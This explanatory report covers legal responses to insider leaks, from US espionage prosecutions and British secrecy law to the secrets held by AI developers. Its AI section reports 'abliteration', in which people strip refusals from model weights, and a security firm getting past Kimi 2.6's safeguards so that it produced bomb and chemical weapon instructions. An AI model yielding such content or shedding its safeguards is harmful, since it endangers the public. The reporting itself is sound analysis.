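# Legal and policy responses to insider leaks of sensitive technical information

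## What is an insider leak, and what secrets do governments and AI developers hold?

An insider leak occurs when someone discloses, without permission, information they have access to through their work. The leaker may be a civil servant, a soldier, a contractor or a company employee, and the recipient may be a foreign government, a competitor, a newspaper, an official or anyone online. The best-known cases involve state secrets. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, and Edward Snowden gave journalists documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. Democratic governments respond to such leaks by using criminal law, withdrawing access, requiring secrecy contracts, reviewing manuscripts before publication, monitoring staff and providing official channels for complaints.

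Companies that build advanced AI now hold technical information that governments also want to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of AI models, which may be worth billions, and warns that one compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes. But these companies are private, and most of what they know is not legally a state secret. How well the comparison with state secrets holds depends a good deal on who received the information and whether the insider disclosed something the recipient can use or a fact about a danger.

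### Hacking, spying, accidents and whistleblowing

News reports use "leak" for almost any escape of information, so the word needs some fencing off.

An insider leak differs from a hack because the insider already has access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a computer system to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, notes that outsiders must get past a company's defences, while insiders already have a login and know their way around. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* describes both kinds of exposure. Independent security researchers, who were outsiders, told the newspaper that they had found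 bugs through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal communications. The newspaper had also seen emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing, and workers leaked what followed by describing it to the newspaper without authority to speak publicly.

Spying means gathering or passing on secrets for a foreign power, and it overlaps with leaking. An employee who sells a company's files to a foreign state does both. An employee who spies only by collecting material their job gave them no access to has not leaked in the sense used here. An October 2026 arrest shows how the two can mix. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that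 Alfozan used an employee AI tool to look up which executives would be meeting Saudi ministers. If the charge is right, the recorder captured conversations Alfozan had no permission to hear. The alleged lookup used access that came with the job, so it would be a leak only if the results went to someone else.

US security policy tends to group different kinds of insider conduct together. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorised access to do harm, and its examples include espionage, unauthorised disclosure, sabotage and workplace violence. *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the Obama administration's national policy for putting "seemingly disparate acts" under one heading. The criticism is fair as a matter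 of definition, though the grouping makes sense for a security office, which watches the same computers whatever the motive. But the grouping is a poor guide to how much harm a disclosure does. It also covers conduct that discloses nothing, such as the case mentioned in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of an AI model by tampering with code.

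An accidental exposure differs from an insider leak in that nobody decides to disclose anything. In March 2026, a default setting in the content management system of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made uploaded files public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 internal documents were exposed, including draft announcements of an unreleased model. The headline used the word "leak", although no insider had chosen to reveal the model.

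Whistleblowing is the hardest of the four to separate. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly as a member of an organisation disclosing illegal or unethical activity there to internal or external authorities or to the public. Under that definition, many leakers are whistleblowers. Lawful whistleblowing is narrower, covering only reports of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger that a statute names, made through the channels it allows. Sending a document to an official can therefore be lawful even when giving the same document to a journalist would be a leak.

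Sometimes the parties dispute what a person had permission to share. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details. The public statements don't show what Korbak had permission to share, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a leak.

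### How a government classifies information

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure could harm national security. In the United States, a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets the main rules. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. A separate statute makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists.

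Only the president, the vice president, the heads of designated agencies, and officials with a written delegation can make the initial decision to classify information. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies. A much larger group applies the markings day to day, because anyone who copies or summarises secret material must carry its marking over to the new document. Agencies write guides that list which facts are secret and at what level. ISOO examined nine of these guides that fiscal year and found faults in all but one. Some did not give proper reasons for secrecy, and two did not state a level for every item.

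The official can classify information for the first time only under certain conditions. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, which excludes most of what a private company develops for itself. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as military plans, intelligence sources, codes, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under the order, the official must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

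The expected damage then fixes the level:

- Confidential: disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Officials must use their judgment to distinguish "serious" from "exceptionally grave" damage, since no formula separates them, and when in doubt they must choose the lower classification level. The document must show its level, who classified it, the reason, and a date or event that ends the classification. Classification lasts ten years by default and usually 25 at most, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leaked document does not automatically lose its classification, even if it is widely published.

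The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Someone with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it within the agency, which must protect them from retribution. They may also appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. A challenge does not permit anyone to show the document to an outsider while it is pending.

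To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know". The clearance is a government's decision that the person may receive classified information. A need to know exists when someone in the executive branch determines that the person requires the particular information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give its holder access to all Top Secret files. Under the order, an analyst who shows a document to a cleared colleague with no need to see it has made an unauthorised disclosure, as has an analyst who shows it to a reporter, though few people would consider the two equally serious.

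### What an AI developer holds

A private developer has no such system by default, so the company decides what is confidential, who may see it and what employees must sign. Unlike most government files, some of what it holds is working technology.

| What the developer holds | What it is | What a recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained AI model | A capability: anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model |
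| Source code | Human-readable programs for training, running and testing models | Part of a capability: working tools, of limited use without data, chips or weights |
| Model architecture | The design of the network: its components, their sizes and their connections | Knowledge that helps in building a similar model |
| Training methods | The choice of data, the sequence of training stages, and the settings that worked | Knowledge that can spare a competitor failed experiments |
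| Evaluation materials | Test questions, tasks, answer keys and grading rules | Mostly knowledge, though some tests contain hazardous detail |
| Evaluation results | Scores, transcripts and conclusions | Knowledge of what a model can do and how it behaves |
| Incident reports | Accounts of failures and misuse | Knowledge of what went wrong, and sometimes of a weakness still open to attack |

Weights are the clearest case of a leaked capability. A large model contains billions of these numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and someone who copies the finished weights avoids nearly all of that expense. Running a very large model still requires powerful hardware, so the weights are worth far more to a state or a rival company than to a hobbyist with a laptop.

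The recipient also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on somebody else's machines. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, which is called "abliteration". This is common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models listed under the word "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Stolen weights would carry similar risks, and closed models are on average more capable. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

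Code, architectures and training methods are most useful to someone who already has chips and engineers. The *AI Security Priorities* agenda cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for the benefit of China, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced AI training. (A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.) Such documents are not a working model, but they help a developer build one sooner. These kinds of information are also hard to keep separate. Five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. Stealing weights requires copying a very large file, whereas an employee can take a training method by remembering it.

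An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and the word covers both the test materials and the results. The materials become less useful once they circulate, because a model trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident, scores higher without a matching gain in ability. Researchers call this data contamination. A test of dangerous knowledge may also contain that knowledge, for instance in its answer key. Some evaluation material may also be a state secret. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a June 2026 order directing US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyberattack abilities of AI models.

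Results and incident reports mostly convey knowledge, often about a risk to other people. How much else they convey depends on how detailed they are. Mindgard, an AI security company, got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. A reader who learns only that this happened knows that the safeguards are weak, but a full transcript would show how to repeat the attack and might include the recipes. Incident reports that describe an unfixed security hole raise the same problem. An employee who wants to warn people can often remove such details first, which is not possible with weights.

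### Four model cases

The law treats the following hypothetical cases very differently. In each, an employee of a private AI developer in a democracy discloses material that they have access to through their job and have promised the company in writing to keep confidential. The company has not agreed to the disclosure, and no government has classified the material.

1. The sale. An employee copies the weights of the company's most capable model and sells them to a foreign state.
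2. The posting. An employee who believes that no single company should control such a model posts its weights online, where anyone can download them, and takes no money for it.
3. The press disclosure. An employee gives a journalist an evaluation showing that a model has a dangerous ability which the company has not disclosed.
4. The report. An employee gives that same evaluation to a government official or to an outside evaluator, and to nobody else.

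## When is leaking state secrets a crime in the United States?

No single American law makes it a crime to disclose classified information as such. Prosecutors choose from several statutes and often charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917, which predates the modern classification system. Most of the Act's provisions protect information "relating to the national defense", usually called national defense information. To convict under those provisions, a jury must find that the leaked material fits that description, regardless of its classification marking.

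Mulligan and Elsea (2023) call the law a patchwork in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a report for the US Congress. The charge depends on what was leaked, who received it, how the leaker obtained it and the leaker's state of mind.

### What prosecutors must prove

Four provisions in title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code, matter most for leaks.

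| Provision | Information | Recipient | State of mind | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d), for people with lawful access | Documents or information relating to the national defense | Anyone not entitled to receive it | Wilfulness; for information as opposed to documents, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| 793(e), for people with unauthorised possession | The same | The same; keeping the material can be enough | The same | 10 years |
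| 794(a) | The same | A foreign government, party or armed force, or its agent or citizen | Intent or reason to believe the material is to be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in listed cases |
| 798 | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Anyone unauthorised | Knowledge and wilfulness | 10 years |

Section 793(d) applies to people who have lawful access to the material, and 793(e) applies to people whose possession is unauthorised. An analyst who reads a secret report at work and emails it to a friend had lawful access, so 793(d) applies. If the same analyst takes the report home, possession there is unauthorised and 793(e) applies. Both subsections also cover people who keep material and show it to nobody. Keeping it is a crime under 793(d) only if the holder refuses an official's demand to return it, while 793(e) requires no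 demand.

Both subsections, which appear in the US Code under the heading *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, list physical things such as documents, photographs, plans and notes, and then add "information" that the holder "has reason to believe could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Courts have applied that condition only to "information". Prosecutors must therefore prove an extra element against someone who repeats the contents of a report in conversation, but not against someone who hands over the report itself.

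Neither subsection defines who is "not entitled to receive" the material. Judge Phillips, one of the appeal judges in the Morison case discussed below, thought the classification rules supplied the definition. On that reading, a journalist or spouse without a clearance is plainly not entitled.

Section 794 deals with what the courts call classic spying. It can cover the same acts as section 793, but the appeal court in Morison said the critical difference was the recipient. Section 794 applies to helping any foreign nation, hostile or not. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, received a life sentence in 1987 for spying for Israel, an ally. Nathan Laatsch, who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, offered secrets to a friendly state and pleaded guilty in August 2026. A death sentence is possible only if the offence exposed an American agent who died as a result, directly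 concerned matters such as nuclear weapons, war plans or codes, or, under a separate clause, involved passing military information to an enemy in wartime.

Section 798 is the only one of the four that requires the information to be classified. It covers a narrow range of secrets, mainly codes, ciphers and intercepted communications. The disclosure must either prejudice US safety or interests or benefit a foreign government to the detriment of the United States.

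Carelessness can also be criminal. Section 793(f) covers people who lose defense material through gross negligence, or who know that it has gone missing and fail to report it. Prosecutors rarely use the negligence provision. Mulligan and Elsea found one civilian charged under it since 2000, an FBI agent suspected of supplying secrets to a Chinese national over twenty years. He pleaded guilty to making false statements instead.

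Outside the Espionage Act, prosecutors can charge theft of government property, misuse of a government computer, exposure of a covert agent, or removal of classified material to an unauthorised place. Nuclear secrets have their own offences. The theft statute can apply even to unclassified material. The government used it against Jonathan Randel, a drug enforcement official who leaked restricted, unclassified documents to a journalist. Giving a reporter sensitive but unclassified information is generally not a crime, however. According to Fox News' *Ex-Senate Intel gatekeeper James Wolfe sentenced to two months in prison*, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson made that point later, in 2018, when she sentenced Wolfe, the security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, to two months for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

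### What counts as "relating to the national defense"

The leading case on the phrase "national defense" involved a Soviet agent, Mikhail Gorin, who bought reports from an employee of US naval intelligence. The reports mostly covered the activities of Japanese people in the United States. Gorin's lawyers argued that the Act covered only the kinds of places and things it listed, such as ships, forts and codes. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). It read "national defense" very broadly, to mean the armed forces and the related activities of national preparedness.

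A criminal law that broad risks being unconstitutionally vague, because people cannot tell in advance what it forbids. The Court held that the required state of mind limits the law enough to avoid this problem. Under the provisions Gorin had broken, the accused must intend, or have reason to believe, that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The justices took this to require bad faith, and a person acting in bad faith has little basis for claiming a lack of warning.

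Lower courts later added limits of their own. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had used magazines and other open sources to compile reports on the American aviation industry for Germany. Since then the government has had to show that the information was closely held. The courts in Morison also required that disclosure could damage the United States or be useful to an enemy, but the government need not prove that any damage occurred.

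Formally, a classification stamp does not settle whether a leak is a crime. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) states that leaking classified information does not necessarily violate the Espionage Act. Judge Phillips explained that if the stamp were conclusive, the Act would become a general government secrets law, which Congress has refused to pass, and officials could use it against people who had merely embarrassed them.

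In practice, a classification stamp gives prosecutors most of what they need for a conviction. It is strong evidence that the government held the information closely, and judges seldom second-guess officials about what would harm national security. In the 2012 prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge reasoned that an employee trained in the classification system would know why the information mattered, so the classification itself was strong evidence of "reason to believe". Defendants can still argue that the material was harmless or already public, an argument that seriously weakened the prosecution of Thomas Drake, described below.

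### What "willfully" means, and why a good motive is no defence

Samuel Loring Morison, a US naval intelligence analyst, sent classified satellite photographs of a Soviet naval vessel to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. Morison argued that the Espionage Act is aimed at spies, and that he had given the photographs to a publication rather than a foreign power. He also said he wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat and support a larger defence budget. The government replied that he wanted money and a job at *Jane's*.

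A jury convicted Morison in 1985, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1988. Morison knew that the photographs were classified and deliberately gave them to someone with no right to have them. That was enough for "willfully", so the judges did not need to decide which account of his motive was true. In other areas of law, the Supreme Court has described willfulness as knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. Under that definition, Morison's motive was irrelevant, because a person can know that an act is illegal and still believe it is right.

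One trial judge has also required prosecutors to prove a bad-faith purpose, either to harm the United States or to aid a foreign government. The case began in 2005, when prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, with conspiring to pass on defense secrets. Pentagon analyst Lawrence Franklin had given them information, and prosecutors said they relayed what they learned to others, including Israeli officials and a reporter. Much of the case concerned things people had said to each other, so the extra condition for "information" applied. The judge derived the bad-faith requirement by reading that condition together with "willfully". The government dropped the case in 2009, reportedly in part because of that ruling.

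Other courts have not followed *Rosen*. If they had, a leaker who spoke to a reporter out of concern for the public might have had a real defence. The judges in the cases against Drake and Kiriakou held that having reason to believe the information could cause harm does not require wishing to cause it. The judge in Kiriakou's case also noted that the appeals court had cast doubt on *Rosen*'s interpretation. Even on its most generous reading, *Rosen* would not have helped someone who handed over documents, as most of the well-known leakers did.

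Morison argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and a free press, covers disclosures to newspapers. The appeals court rejected this argument, comparing an employee who takes secret files to a thief and ruling that the amendment does not excuse the theft. Mulligan and Elsea report that no American court has acquitted a leaker on the grounds that the public interest in the information justified the disclosure.

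The courts' position is defensible, because an employee sees only part of the picture and may not know which detail in a document identifies a source. If sincere belief were a defence, every clearance holder could in effect declassify documents. But the rule treats exposing a crime the same as exposing a warship, and leaves prosecutors to distinguish between them when deciding whom to charge. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, supporting a pardon for Morison in 1998, warned that "an evenhanded prosecution of leakers could imperil an entire administration". His point was that officials leak all the time and almost none face charges. President Clinton granted the pardon in 2001.

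### From the Pentagon Papers to online chat rooms

The prosecution of Daniel Ellsberg might have tested this much earlier. In 1971 a grand jury indicted Ellsberg and Anthony Russo, a colleague at the Rand Corporation, under section 793 and for conspiracy and misuse of government property. The trial ran for more than two months. It then emerged that the government had tapped telephones, destroyed evidence and ordered a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The judge ended the case in 1973 without a verdict, so it did not establish whether the leak itself was a crime.

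Prosecutions of people who talked to the press were rare for many years after Morison. They became much more common from 2009, under President Obama, and some of the early ones went badly for prosecutors. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), faced ten felony charges for giving the *Baltimore Sun* information about mismanaged programmes. Much of the material was unclassified or already public, and the judge ruled that the substitutes prosecutors offered for secret evidence would not let Drake present a proper defence. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer, and the judge called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

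The digital cases were much larger. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Baghdad, downloaded more than 250,000 diplomatic cables and video of an airstrike that killed civilians, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. A court-martial acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, which can carry the death penalty, but convicted on the remaining charges. Edward Snowden left the country before the authorities could arrest him. The complaint against him alleges theft of government property and violations of sections 793(d) and 798. A trial looks unlikely because Russia has granted him citizenship.

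Reality Winner and Daniel Hale are closer to the popular idea of a whistleblower. Winner, an NSA contractor, sent the news site *The Intercept* a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. Hale, a former Air Force analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes. Jack Teixeira, an airman who worked in information technology, is harder to classify. He posted transcriptions and photographs of dozens of intelligence documents, many about the war in Ukraine, for members of an online chat group, without involving a newspaper or trying to advance a cause.

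The table lists these prosecutions alongside the most recent cases and others in which someone disclosed secrets to the press, to an author or online.

| Person | Recipient | Main charge | Plea or verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Newspapers | Section 793, conspiracy, conversion of government property | Mistrial, charges dropped (1973) | None |
| Morison | *Jane's Defence Weekly* | Section 793, conversion of government property | Guilty verdict (1985) | 2 years; later pardoned |
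| Leibowitz, FBI contract translator | A blogger | Section 798 | Guilty plea | 20 months |
| Drake | *Baltimore Sun* | Ten felonies, five under the Espionage Act | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour | 1 year's probation, 240 hours' community service |
| Kiriakou | Journalists | Espionage Act, exposing a covert officer | Guilty plea to exposing the officer | 30 months |
| Manning | WikiLeaks | Military charges, including Espionage Act violations and aiding the enemy | Part plea, part court-martial verdict (2013) | 35 years; commuted, ended 2017 |
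| Snowden | *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* | Sections 793(d) and 798, theft | No trial | None |
| Sachtleben, FBI contractor | Associated Press | Espionage Act | Guilty plea to two counts | 43 months |
| Kim, State Department contractor | Fox News | Section 793(d), false statements | Guilty plea to the 793(d) count | 13 months |
| Petraeus, former CIA director | Biographer | Removing classified material | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour | 2 years' probation, $100,000 fine |
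| Sterling, former CIA officer | *New York Times* reporter | Espionage Act and others | Guilty verdict on nine counts | 42 months |
| Winner | *The Intercept* | Section 793(e) | Guilty plea | 63 months |
| Hale | A reporter | Espionage Act, theft | Guilty plea to one count | 45 months |
| Schulte, former CIA engineer | WikiLeaks | Espionage Act, computer hacking | Guilty verdict | 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes |
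| Teixeira | Online chat group | Section 793 | Guilty plea to six counts | 15 years |
| Rahman, CIA employee | People who had no right to the documents | Retention and transmission | Guilty plea to two counts | 37 months |
| Bolton | Wife and daughter | Eight counts under 793(d), ten under 793(e) | Guilty plea to one retention count | 6 months, $2.25 million fine |
| Perez-Lugones | *Washington Post* reporter | Section 793(e) | Indicted January 2026 | |
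| Brinksman | Newsletter publisher | Transmission | Arrested October 2026 | |

Everyone in the table leaked information. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving or publishing leaked information. The closest it has come is prosecuting Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, whom it accused of soliciting Manning's material and helping to obtain it. Assange pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count in 2024 and went free, after about five years in a British prison.

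### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016. According to court records reported by Space War, a defence news site, he printed two top-secret documents about a foreign ally's plans against an adversary, photographed them and sent the pictures to people not authorized to see them. By October 18, 2024, the documents were on social media with their classification markings showing. Rahman kept sharing secrets into November, then began deleting work from his computer. A grand jury indicted him on November 7, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

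Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones was indicted on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of keeping it, according to a Justice Department statement that EIN Presswire published as *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. He was a systems engineer for a government contractor and had held a top-secret clearance for many years. The indictment alleges that between October 2025 and January 2026 he printed or copied reports in a secure facility, carried them out and passed information from them to a reporter, who used it in at least five articles. FBI agents searched the home of the reporter, who worked for *The Washington Post*, during the investigation. Investigators also say they found messages on Perez-Lugones's phone in which he discussed the material and told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions.

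Ian Brinksman, another contractor with a top-secret clearance, faces a similar charge. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that prosecutors accuse him of giving classified intelligence to his girlfriend, who publishes a newsletter on Substack. The FBI compared records of the reports he opened with the dates and contents of her articles and, according to its affidavit, found at least five articles that mirrored classified reports. A senior Justice Department official stressed that Brinksman had looked at material far outside his duties and knew that she meant to publish. The first allegation would help to prove wilfulness. Neither Brinksman nor Perez-Lugones had been convicted at the time of the news reports, and an indictment or arrest is not proof of guilt.

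John Bolton's case looks quite different. Bolton was President Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019 and later became a prominent critic of Trump. While in office he kept diary-like notes and sent them to his wife and daughter through personal email and a messaging app. Some of the notes contained top-secret information about foreign military plans and covert American operations. Hackers believed to have links to Iran later broke into the email account. Bolton reported the break-in but did not tell investigators that the account held defense secrets.

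John Bolton pleaded guilty to retaining national defense information, as charged in Count 12, according to *Former U.S. National Security Advisor, John R. Bolton II, Pleads Guilty*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. Two other accounts are less exact. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Trump national security adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison* (2026) first describes the crime as sending classified information to relatives, and later as illegal retention. Eurasia Review's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton II Sentenced* describes it as both transmission and retention.

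According to *The John Bolton indictment probably counts as a media leak case*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, counts 1 to 8 of the indictment concerned sending documents, under section 793(d), and counts 9 to 18 concerned keeping them, under 793(e). Bolton's plea deal left him with one conviction, for unlawfully keeping defense information. It disposed of the other 17 counts, including all those for sending material to his family, although he acknowledged having sent it.

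The Reporters Committee counts the case as a media leak because Bolton apparently meant to use the notes for a memoir. That is a very loose use of the term. According to the indictment, none of the classified information listed in the charges appeared in the published book, and there is no evidence that Bolton's relatives passed anything on.

Prosecutors asked for five years, the longest sentence considered in the plea agreement, while Bolton's lawyers asked for probation. On December 4, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced Bolton to six months and a $2.25 million fine. Bolton also loses his federal pension. His lawyers said that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously been prosecuted for keeping a private diary of classified information. When the judge asked whether typing up notes was different from taking home marked documents, the prosecutor called it "a little bit worse" because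 Bolton had then sent the notes over unprotected systems.

### Why the sentences differ so much

Winner was sentenced to 63 months for leaking one report, more than ten times Bolton's term, although Bolton had shared over a thousand pages of notes, some of them secret. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave classified material to his biographer but was not charged under the Espionage Act and served no time in prison. These cases might suggest that the law treats powerful people more leniently.

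High rank does seem to help a defendant at sentencing, though it can also count against him. The judge who sentenced Bolton held his position against him, saying that he "should have known better". Bolton's long public career and his age, 78, counted in his favour, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-Trump national security aide Bolton gets 6 months in prison*. RadarOnline's *John Bolton Sentenced to 6 Months in Prison* (2026), a tabloid account, adds that the judge thought two to three years would normally fit the crime. It reports that he reduced this to about a year for age and service, then went lower because Iranian threats might make prison dangerous for Bolton. Few junior employees can point to four decades of government service or letters from a former vice president, so a senior official can fare better without any open favour.

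Petraeus benefited mainly from the prosecutors' choice of charge. The judge thought the agreed $40,000 fine was too low and raised it to the maximum of $100,000. But prosecutors have also reduced charges for people with no rank. James Hitselberger, a Navy contract linguist who gave classified material to a research archive at Stanford University, faced three Espionage Act counts and ended up with a misdemeanour conviction and a sentence of time served. The strength of the evidence also matters, as Drake's case showed.

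The recipient matters most clearly in the statute, which raises the maximum sentence from ten years to life if the secrets go to a foreign state. Among people in the table who gave material to established news outlets, prison terms run from 13 to 63 months. Teixeira, Manning and Schulte, whose material reached an online chat group or WikiLeaks, were sentenced to 15, 35 and 40 years. The amount taken may matter more than where it ended up or whether editors had a chance to hold back dangerous details. These three took much more than the others did, and large leaks produce more counts, each with its own maximum. Rahman's documents also reached social media, and he received 37 months.

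Harm is the hardest factor for outsiders to judge. Prosecutors need only show potential damage to win a conviction, so a trial may never establish what damage a leak did. In Bolton's case, they argued that the email hack had placed secrets "directly in the hands" of an adversary. That is a more concrete harm than the public record shows for many press leaks, yet the judge imposed a tenth of the sentence prosecutors sought. Bolton had no wish to help Iran, which presumably helped reduce his sentence, even though a good motive could not have prevented his conviction.

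Officials presented the sentence as a warning to every clearance holder, but it is uncertain whether prosecution deters leaks. Past cases are a poor guide to what the next leaker can expect. There are few of them, most ended in plea bargains, and the largest differences between them often arose when prosecutors decided which charges to bring and which to drop, before a judge had any say.

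## How do other democracies punish leakers, and does any accept a public-interest defence?

Of the countries compared here, only Canada has a secrecy statute that gives intelligence staff a public-interest defence, which acquits a leaker if the public benefit of the disclosure outweighed its harm. No reported case shows anyone using it successfully. Britain, Australia and Israel offer leaking officials no equivalent. Some leakers in Europe have won on similar grounds at the European Court of Human Rights, but only years after losing in their national courts.

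### Britain: short sentences and no defence

Section 2 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1911 covered almost any official document, however trivial. Clive Ponting, a defence ministry official, sent a member of parliament papers about the sinking of an Argentine warship. In 1985 a jury acquitted him, although the judge's directions left little room for an acquittal. Parliament replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers fewer subjects, mainly intelligence, defence, international relations and criminal investigations. The new Act also dropped the "interest of the State" wording that Ponting had relied on. According to the case note *Regina v Shayler*, Parliament considered and rejected a public-good defence.

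The 1989 Act is strictest with intelligence officers. Under section 1, present and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure was damaging, as they must for most other officials. The maximum sentence is two years, as Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017) noted when it criticised proposals to raise it. The US Espionage Act allows ten years per count for a leak to the press.

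David Shayler, an officer of the Security Service (MI5) from 1991 to 1996, tested the Act. Shayler gave *The Mail on Sunday* documents classified up to Top Secret, and prosecutors alleged that the newspaper paid a substantial sum. Shayler's lawyers said the disclosures exposed illegal and inefficient work that had put lives at risk. In the House of Lords' *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the country's highest court at the time ruled that sections 1 and 4 of the Act left no room for a public-interest defence. (Section 4 covers, among other things, intercepted communications.)

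The Lords also held that this was compatible with the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the ban was not absolute. An officer could take a concern to the police, the Attorney General or a minister, or ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court. If the court upheld the refusal, the officer had to accept it. This reasoning depends heavily on the permission route working. An officer who thinks the service has broken the law must ask for official permission to tell the public, then challenge any refusal in a case where much of the evidence is secret.

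A court convicted Shayler on 4 November 2002, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, and sentenced him to six months in prison. UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011) pointed out that the Lords had not considered section 5, which applies to journalists and others who pass on leaked material. The Lords also left unsettled whether a leaker could plead necessity, the argument that someone broke the law to prevent a greater danger. Law Gazette's *Disclosing documents without lawful authority* reported that the Court of Appeal had accepted this defence in principle.

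In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, leaked an email in which the US National Security Agency asked for help spying on UN Security Council delegations before a possible vote on invading Iraq. *The Observer* published it, and prosecutors charged Gun under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989. Her lawyers prepared a defence of necessity, arguing that she had leaked the email to try to prevent deaths in an unlawful war, and asked for the government's legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, saying that it no longer had a realistic prospect of conviction, and gave little further explanation.

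The case collapsed without setting a precedent, so it is unknown whether a necessity defence would have succeeded. As in the American case against Thomas Drake, prosecuting the leak could have required the government to disclose more in court than it wanted to.

Britain punishes leaks to foreign states far more heavily than other leaks. Section 1 of the National Security Act 2023 carries a maximum of life imprisonment for obtaining, copying, keeping or disclosing "protected information". Information is protected if access to it is restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests, or if one would reasonably expect it to be. Prosecutors must also prove that the accused had a purpose they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests, and that they acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one.

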